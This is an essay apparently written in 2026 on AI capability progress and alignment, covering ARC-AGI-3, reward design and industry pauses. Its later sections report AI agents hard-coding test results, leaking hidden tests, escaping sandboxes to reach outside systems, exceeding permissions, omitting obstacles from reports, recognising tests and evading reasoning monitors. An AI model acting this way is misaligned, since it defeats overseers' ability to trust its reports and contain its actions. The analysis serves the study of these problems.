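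With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The foundation set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The result contradicted one of the foundation's predictions, that even if models eventually finished the games, they would need many more actions than people.

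### Practice before the test

The action count, which is E in Chollet's formula, covers only actions taken inside the game. A model can have a low E because its prior knowledge, P, is very high, for example if its developer first had it practice for a million actions on similar games.

Outsiders can't inspect that practice, but there are some signs of it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a kind of overfitting in which a model benefits from having seen a lot of material about a test, even if it has never seen the particular puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct names for the ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC.

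The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares ARC-AGI-3 with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

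This is the best public evidence that broad practice explains part of the rise, but it concerns one model and a few games. Astra is much stronger than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, and in its notes it invented a compact notation for each game's objects, positions and plans. It would not have needed one if it had memorized the solutions. It may have learned the general habit of writing such notations from practice, but people also learn to take notes before they meet the problems they use them for.

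### Words, eyes and the size of a childhood

A child who takes in 20,000 words a day reaches about 110 million by the age of fifteen. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words:

27 × 10^12 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 245,000 childhoods

For Chinchilla in 2022, the figure was about ten thousand. Models have become far more capable since then, but by this measure they are no closer to learning language from the amount a child encounters.

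At four bytes per token, Qwen3's text comes to about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes, close to LeCun's estimate of 1.2 × 10^14 for what a child's eyes take in by the age of four. But successive moments of sight are very similar, so the useful amount is smaller. At the other extreme, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people's behaviour reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. Over the same 16,000 waking hours that would be

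16,000 × 3,600 × 10 / 8 = 72 million bytes

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million because one counts all the information that reaches the brain and the other counts only what people act on. Neither measures how much information the child learned from.

The BabyLM challenge avoids this problem by training models on no more than 100 million words. Its 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, close to the 89 percent that individual people score. On simple questions about how the world works, it got about 58 percent, where guessing would get 50. So ordinary neural networks can learn most grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but not common sense. This fits LeCun's view that common sense comes mainly from watching. Yet in the part of the contest that added images, no team beat the organisers' baseline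 models, so images have not yet made up for what the text lacked, though captioned pictures are a poor substitute for moving around a house.

In a narrow field, a system can learn from very little. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than ten times the best score of the large language models in May 2025, but the model can't do anything else.

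Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people could therefore refer either to training or to the finished model. He is clearly right that training is inefficient. But the finished model can also learn, picking up the rules of a game from what is in its context, and in ARC-AGI-3 it needed less experience than the median person. Evolution was likewise an inefficient process that produced efficient learners.

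### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a very short time. The foundation's human players tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game. Patel's video editors take six months to learn what he likes. That is about 1,040 working hours, more than 6,000 times as long as the players spent on each game.

Tests with longer material have given worse results. For *CL-bench* (2026), researchers at Tencent and Fudan University wrote 500 contexts containing information that a model could not have learned in training, such as invented rules or new technical manuals, and set tasks that depended on them. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure is probably out of date, but the design is useful because facts from training don't help. Engineers are finding ways around the limits of context. Faisal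 reports that in the winning research paper in this year's ARC Prize, a model could use code to search a complete history of what it had seen and done.

The alternative is to change the weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured the damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a small language model new facts and then checked how well it still answered questions on other subjects:

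| What the training changed | Fall in the old score |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89 percent |
| A small set of added weights (LoRA) | 71 percent |
| Only the memory slots most specific to the new facts | 11 percent |

The third method works because the model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for any one token. The researchers updated only the slots that the model used heavily for the new facts and rarely for ordinary text. The model learned as many new facts as it did with the other methods.

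The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that a model forgot less when it learned a new task by RL than when it learned from examples of correct answers, even if it ended up equally good at the task. In RL the model tries its own answers and training reinforces the good ones, so it tends to settle on a solution close to what it already did. Training on written examples can change its behaviour much more. The more the model's answers on the new task had changed, the more it tended to forget.

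These results support Sutton's opinion that forgetting is curable, at least for single tasks and lists of facts. They give less support to his view that deep learning needs a thorough reworking, since both experiments used ordinary gradient descent. If a company used these methods to let a released model keep learning, that would count as a discovery under the list proposed earlier for testing Amodei's claim, even though the learning rule would be old. Nobody has published an experiment in which a model worked at one job for months and improved as much as a new employee would.

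### Problems that nobody had solved

If people have already solved a test, a model might do well on it by remembering something similar. Research mathematics is a harder case, and a computer can often check the answer.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, falls between the two. Mathematicians wrote its problems and kept most of them private. When Epoch launched the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Epoch later corrected many faulty problems and reduced the group to 43, so scores before and after are not strictly comparable. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the tier saturated. However, each problem was designed to have an answer, and somebody already knew it.

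Open problems remove this objection only if nobody has solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he had marked them open because he didn't know of a solution.

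In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and it took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers fluids with a smooth outside force acting on them, which the prize rules allow. It doesn't settle whether the equations can break down without such a force.

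Mathematicians generally believe the proof because the Lean code compiles, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but they are less sure how much of the idea was the system's own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also using AI tools, were close to a solution. OpenAI started its main effort after hearing rumours of success. Buckmaster suspects the company knew about their approach, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

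The agents also used about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. A person who thought at 150 words a minute in ordinary working hours would need

10^11 / (150 × 60 × 8 × 250) ≈ 5,600 years

This is much closer to Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice than to the one with 100. Most of those words presumably went into failed attempts.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first errors, and Mint's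 *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces them to a sign error in one paper that also affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but people still have to check the rest, so it is too early to count all 722 as discoveries.

The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as the standard Lean library states it. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have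 been proved unable to accept a false one.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relies on a technique that fails for whole numbers. He found a chain of transformations to replace that technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet expert in them. 韓 reports in *黎曼猜想獲Lean社群認證 Claude AI協助破解167年難題* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication and then two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution.

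These proofs refute the idea that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people have written, because nobody had written them. They also damage LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If each line of the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake and nobody could repair it, the chance of a correct proof would be

(1 − 10^−6)^17,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−8

The proof exists because Lean reports mistakes and the model can try again. Few other kinds of work have a comparable way to check for mistakes, so the proof is only limited evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

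### Work that no program can check

Amodei's main technical doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify. The Navier–Stokes paper is relevant because a program could check its logic but not its explanation. The logic was right, but Buckmaster called the 166 pages "a terribly written paper", and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Similarly, Alpöge withheld a machine-written draft of his proof, more than 250,000 pages long, because nobody could read it. OpenAI was in a hurry and may not have tried hard to make its paper readable, so this evidence is only suggestive.

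Models have improved at some work that people have to judge. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare a model's reports, plans and presentations with those of another professional, without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports that the model's work was rated at least as good in 39 percent of comparisons for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December. But a company can train a model directly on such work, using expert judgements as the reward. The rise therefore shows that models can learn tasks that have no automatic check, but not that skill carried over to these tasks from mathematics and code.

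Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models for short passages of fiction in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers, who didn't know the source of each passage, strongly preferred the people's writing when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages. The model's general ability was not enough to win that preference without further training on the particular author. The models are a year old and the passages were at most 450 words long, so the study doesn't show whether the results hold for newer models or for novels.

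Computer use lies in between, because a program can check whether a file is in the right folder but not whether an email was tactful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that model the best in the world at it. How good that is depends on the scoring. OSWorld 2.0, a test of work with ordinary software, has two scoring rules, and a rule that gives credit for part of a task can make an agent look much better than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent has ten things to do and gets each right 93 percent of the time. With credit for each part it scores 93 percent. If only a perfect result counts, it scores

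0.93^10 ≈ 48 percent

Partial credit better measures progress in ability, but an employer who has to find and fix the one mistake will care more about the stricter rule.

### Which predictions have failed

Chollet was right for several years that larger language models alone did badly on his puzzles. Scores first rose sharply with reasoning models, which differ from earlier models in more than size. But neural networks came to do well on the puzzles before researchers had found a different way to learn. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that general AI still needed new ideas. It may still be right, but its second and third tests have not required any ideas outside the known methods. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so a low score might not mean that the task is easy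 for people and hard for AI.

Marcus's case that developers must build symbols into a system is weaker than it was, because Astra invented its own symbolic notation without anyone adding a separate part for it. He can still point out that the proofs depended on Lean, a symbolic program that people wrote. Models can now do something close to two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage: learning a new video game within hours, and turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. However, the ARC games are much simpler than commercial ones.

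Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a short solution nobody had thought of. The first proof has 17 million lines. A short one may still exist, but a machine that could search on a vast scale did not need to find it. Search on that scale might also produce general AI without finding a short solution.

Nobody has refuted Sutton's, Sutskever's and Patel's main predictions, mostly because nobody has tested them. None of these results involved a model that kept learning for months, mastered a whole profession with only as much practice as a person needs, or improved its weights from its own experience after release.

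### A test of learning itself

A laboratory could find out whether broad training or better learning explains the rise by controlling the practice as well as the test:

1. Train two copies of a model that differ only in their RL practice, one on ten genres of game and the other on a hundred, with the same total amount of computing power.
2. Have people who have not seen the practice games write new ones, some close to the practised genres and some with rules unlike any of them.
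3. Give the new games to both models and to human beginners, and count the actions each needs before playing well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners need 50 actions for the familiar kinds of game and 80 for the strange ones. If the model trained on a hundred genres needs 40 and 600, its practice has given it more skills but not a better way to learn. That would support Sutskever's suspicion that each new skill has to be practised separately. If it needs 40 and 70, and the model trained on ten genres does much worse on the strange games, then wide practice has made it a better learner. That would strongly support Amodei, who expects broad RL to generalize as GPT-2 did.

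The same design would also test Patel's claim if it used a job instead of a game and counted weeks of work instead of actions. Only the companies know what their models have been trained on, so an outside group would need their cooperation. The group would also need new games for every test, because a company that has seen the games can train its next model on similar ones.

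## Whether a system can be useful before its goals are right

People who hold the goals view mainly worry about what a very capable machine would do to the world. But a company also needs its model to do what a customer asks, which is a smaller version of the same problem. If a model is useless until its goals are roughly right, companies will have to work on alignment to have a product they can sell, but they can put that work off if a model with poor goals is still useful.

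### The small model that people preferred

As a base model, GPT-3 often did not do what its users wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had written *Prosaic AI alignment* six years earlier.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps, much like those that developers of current models use after pre-training:

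1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some of their own, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had written, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the language model by RL on 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model's scores as the reward. This step needed no further human judgements.

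The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely a contractor is to prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 88 percent. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model was trained on rather noisy opinions.

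In the third step, training raises the reward minus a penalty:

r(y) − β log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

p_old(y) is the probability the model gave answer y after the first step, p_new(y) is the probability it gives now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model mistakenly gives an odd answer a score of 5. If training has made that answer a thousand times more likely than before, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(1000), or about 3.5, which leaves a score of about 1.5. An ordinary answer that scores 2 and is no more likely than before keeps its 2, so it now scores higher than the odd one. OpenAI added the penalty to keep the model from exploiting such mistakes.

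The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

A few tens of thousands of prompts cannot have given the small model all the knowledge in GPT-3. More likely, GPT-3 already had most of the necessary ability and mainly lacked direction. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request. When the better of their texts was added to every request, GPT-3 improved, and the share of comparisons in which people preferred the large InstructGPT to it fell from 85 to 71 percent, so better prompting closed part of the gap.

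But people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for writing or brainstorming, which depend more on following instructions than on difficult reasoning. InstructGPT's training also lowered its scores on some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", although they recovered most of it by mixing in more pre-training. No amount of training to follow instructions would have made the small model good at hard proofs.

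InstructGPT is also evidence about usefulness, not safety. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

### Why rewards are expensive

In pre-training, the right answer is the next word of the text, so nobody has to provide it. In RL, somebody has to supply a task, a place to attempt it, and a grader, which is the program, network or person that turns the result into a reward. For InstructGPT, customers and contractors supplied the tasks, and the reward model was the grader. For a coding agent, an engineer may have to prepare a program with a known fault, install the software it needs, and write tests that only a proper repair will pass.

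If one such task takes an engineer a day, ten thousand of them take

10,000 / 250 = 40 years of work

The estimate of a day is invented. Companies can also have models write and grade some of the tasks, though any mistakes those models make then go into the reward. The leading companies keep most of their spending on this private. But DeepSeek's RL stage took only 5 percent as much computing power as training its underlying model, so chips were not the main obstacle to practising more kinds of work. The broad practice that Amodei is counting on needs people in every new field who can tell good work from bad.

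Graders also affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to improvements ranging from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in RL. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists improving reward models and reducing behaviour that exploits weaknesses in "rewards, graders, tools, or oversight" among the company's current tasks.

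If a grader rejects good work, perhaps because the tests require one particular layout, training discourages a method that was fine. Accepting bad work can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to produce more of it.

### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose an agent has to repair faulty programs and gets a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass. When it tries to fix the fault, the tests pass 30 percent of the time. It can also take a shortcut by leaving the fault in place and adding lines that return the values needed to pass the tests. The shortcut passes 90 percent of the time, but at the start the agent tries it in only 2 percent of attempts.

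In a simplified form of training, the agent chooses each approach in the next round in proportion to how often it earned a reward in the last one. The shortcut succeeds three times as often, so its odds triple each round:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Programs really repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 percent | 31 percent | 29 percent |
| 2 | 16 percent | 39 percent | 25 percent |
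| 4 | 62 percent | 67 percent | 11 percent |
| 6 | 94 percent | 86 percent | 2 percent |

A laboratory that looked only at the test results would see a smooth, impressive learning curve while the agent became nearly worthless to anyone with a broken program. Real training would turn out less badly, because the agent would also get better at actually fixing programs. Still, the example shows why a company can't leave this sort of fault to its safety department alone.

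The engineer could add hidden tests, which the agent never sees. If they catch a share c of the shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.9 × (1 − c) on average, and training stops favouring it when that is less than an honest attempt earns. With honest attempts at 30 percent, the hidden tests must catch more than

1 − 0.3/0.9 = 67 percent

On a harder set of programs, where honest attempts succeed only 3 percent of the time, they must catch more than

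1 − 0.03/0.9 = 97 percent

A grader good enough for easy work may be too weak for hard work, where companies most want their models to improve. The agent may also find a way to read the hidden tests.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done something very similar. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR defines cheating as doing better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. It had never detected a higher rate of cheating in a public model using the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected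 answer.

Sol's 50 percent time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | too long for these tasks to measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 129 days, as Globaia estimates, a factor of 24 corresponds to

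129 × log₂(24) ≈ 590 days

That is more than a year and a half of progress, and it appears or disappears with a scoring rule.

Each of the three ways to treat cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure best shows how much honest work a user would have got, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have done the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to get a pass, but reading the answer key takes much less skill than a week of programming, though it does take some. Leaving those attempts out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

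METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The earlier comparison of scale with new ideas assumed that tests can measure a model's ability, at least roughly. METR could not separate Sol's ability from its goal, because the tasks were a fair test only for a model that was trying to do them. It is also unclear how much of the cheating was due to the model itself, since METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the surrounding instructions can change how often a model cheats. Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it. This reassured METR, which thought that worse tendencies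 would probably have come to light too. If future models look much better behaved, METR will worry that they have learned to avoid detection.

### Useful with supervision

The agents of early 2026 were useful despite such faults. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's staff gave them more and more research work between January and July, and the agents took over some troubleshooting from support teams. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

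Whether an agent is worth using depends on the cost of checking it. Imagine a task that takes a person six hours. The agent does it, the person spends an hour checking, and one time in five the result is bad and the person has to do it over again:

1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 hours

That saves nearly four hours. Now suppose that the agent is wrong just as often but its reports leave out the parts that it skipped, so that the person has to go through everything and needs five hours:

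5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 hours

An agent can make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful if it reports them honestly. If it doesn't, someone has to check everything it did, and it would have been quicker to do the job without it. Wiener's factory owner was similarly safe as long as he checked his warehouse, but as tasks get longer and agents more numerous, checking becomes the part that takes the most work.

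### The pauses and the shelved release

Several times in 2026, companies held back training or a release at least partly because they could not rely on how their models would behave. The first cases followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents went beyond a test the company had set them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI halted work in which its best models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the projects one at a time to decide which could resume. For two weeks it also stopped RL on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

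When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its reasons included the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. One of the lasting burdens is a monitoring system that examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

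Anthropic similarly halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after what Altman called "some extra time" to meet the company's safety and alignment standards, Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports. Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

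At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short on these points and that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

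Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. In the meantime, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the monitors. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI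 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This sounds like a milder form of the problem that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI either found it mild enough to accept or judged that other safeguards made up for it.

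GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes its alignment hard to measure, just as cheating made Sol's ability hard to measure. In some tests, it is also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, and he takes the level scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. He may be right, but the scores would also be level if the model were as well aligned as before.

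### How much the delays prove

Someone who thinks that alignment is not a bottleneck can answer that all these delays were short. The two pauses in RL training add up to 25 days. At the recent rate of about 19 points a year on Epoch's index, they are worth

19 × 25/365 ≈ 1.3 points

This leaves out the projects that stayed on hold for longer, and it leaves out the monitoring. But the monitoring is not ruinous either. Even if it applied to all of a company's computing, and if computing grows fivefold a year, a surcharge of 20 percent would set the company back once, by

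log(1.2) / log(5) ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks

Other models kept coming out. OpenAI's list of releases has GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, during the second pause, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A model released during a pause has mostly finished its training before it, so the September releases are weak evidence of how much the pause set development back. The November releases are better evidence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

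It is also arguable that most of the delays had to do with security. An agent gets out only if it tries to and if the barrier fails. With invented chances of one in a thousand for the attempt and one in a hundred for the failure, a million runs would produce

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 escapes

A barrier ten times better would prevent nine of them, and so would a model that tried a tenth as often. OpenAI worked on both, but before it resumed training in October, it mainly reported repaired software and tighter network limits. This suggests that the second pause ended because the barriers had improved, not because anyone had corrected the model's goals.

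Part of the August delay came from OpenAI's own rules about model capabilities. A perfectly obedient model with Astra's hacking skill would still be dangerous if a criminal used it, so OpenAI would have needed strict controls however well aligned the model was.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss, because no firewall would have made its reports accurate or taught it to ask before exceeding its instructions. OpenAI had finished the model but decided it was not fit to sell. OpenAI set that standard itself, and a less cautious company might have released the model. The decision may also have cost OpenAI little, because GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day, offered what the company called "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. This is a real case of alignment holding back a useful product, but it is only one case, and the delay was a few weeks. Alignment was plainly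 not the bottleneck in building capable systems in 2026, since laboratories went on building better ones.

### What customers notice

Companies now sell alignment as a feature. OpenAI told business customers that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a document too widely, 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test and chose the hardest cases, so the figure may not hold in an ordinary office, but the company's decision to advertise it shows that it thinks buyers want models that avoid these mistakes.

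Developers who buy a model still have to do some of the directing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide recommends spelling out the result they want and which decisions belong to the user. The model should make reasonable assumptions that somebody can reverse, and check before it does anything destructive. Writing these instructions is the same sort of work that the two researchers spent an hour doing on GPT-3's opening text, though an agent that ignores its instructions can now do much more damage.

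Behaviour that makes a system more useful can also lead it to break rules. OpenAI describes a newer model that can work towards an objective for a long time, retrying whenever something fails. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying, and some of its attempts went outside those limits. Customers would pay for persistence, but training that rewards only finished tasks does not teach a model to distinguish a technical obstacle from a prohibition.

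Companies therefore have a strong commercial motive to correct some faults in a system's goals and a weak one to correct others. If an agent writes a program that doesn't work, the customer will complain, and the company can improve the grader. But if the program works, the customer may never find out that the agent used a password it had no permission to use, and will quite possibly give the agent a good rating.

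## Whether good values come with better learning

Customers won't press a company to correct a fault they never notice, but better learning might remove it anyway. A model that needs less practice to learn a skill may also need fewer hints to learn what people want. If so, researchers working on capability would also solve much of alignment. Skeptics say that a machine can know exactly what people value and still not act on it.

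### Understanding, specifying and caring

The best-known exchange on the subject began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which argues that GPT-4 should have made the people at MIRI more hopeful about alignment.

Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing between understanding human values, specifying them, and caring about them. A machine understands human values if it can predict what people will approve of. People have specified their values if they have a function they can use to evaluate any outcome roughly as an ordinary person would. A machine cares about those values if it acts to bring about good outcomes. Understanding doesn't guarantee specification, because a machine that understands human values could lie about them or stay silent.

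Barnett claimed that MIRI had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had gone most of the way towards it. He did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to fail to understand people. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined somebody wishing for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, which a genie could grant by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described Mickey Mouse ordering a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom flooding the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4 rarely makes mistakes of this kind.

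Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a very capable machine to understand human values well enough to predict people's judgements. They thought the hard part was getting those values into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of the values mattered because it made that step harder. In Barnett's admittedly rough summary of their view, pointing a machine in any chosen direction is 99 percent of the problem, and choosing the right direction is the other 1 percent.

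They also asked what GPT-4's moral judgement adds, since a programmer could always have asked a person. One answer is that a program can consult a model thousands of times an hour and show it everything relevant to each decision. That is useful for checking ordinary work, but it leaves Byrnes's worry that a powerful optimizer would seek out the model's mistakes. Suppose the model misjudges one plan in 10,000 and the machine considers a million plans:

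1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 misjudged plans

A few of these may be disasters that the model rates as perfect, and a person who only asks it about sensible plans may never come across one.

Barnett still has a point. In 2016 no program could give reasonable answers to most moral questions, and Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language models this good so early. A year later Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point in terms of behaviour. Language models usually follow instructions as people intend them, and they don't pursue a badly worded goal to its logical extreme. This is some evidence that they care, in the practical sense of acting on a value, but only for the kinds of situation that people have seen.

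### Why knowing more does not settle the goal

A machine that understands people well already has a concept of what they want, so it needs to learn very little more to have a good goal. It only has to be guided by that concept. But it also has a concept of what people will reward, and it could end up being guided by that instead.

AIXI's rule for weighting hypotheses, in which each extra bit halves the weight, shows how this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine ignorant of people would need 10,000 bits to describe "do what people want" and 9,000 bits to describe "do what the graders will reward". A machine that already has a good model of people might need only 20 and 15 bits, because it can refer to ideas it has. The odds in favour of the wrong goal have fallen from 2^1,000 to

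2^5 = 32 to 1

If a wrong goal starts out 32 times as likely as the right one, and each training example that separates them halves those odds, five examples would make the two equally likely. Ten would make the right goal 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

But an example can separate the goals only if the graders reward what people really want when a less careful grader would have rewarded something else. When the graders make one of the systematic mistakes Yudkowsky points to, the example is evidence for the wrong goal, and a better learner would notice this sooner.

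Nobody can measure such description lengths inside a neural network, and gradient descent may not follow this rule closely. The example shows only that better knowledge makes many goals easier to learn, including some nobody wants.
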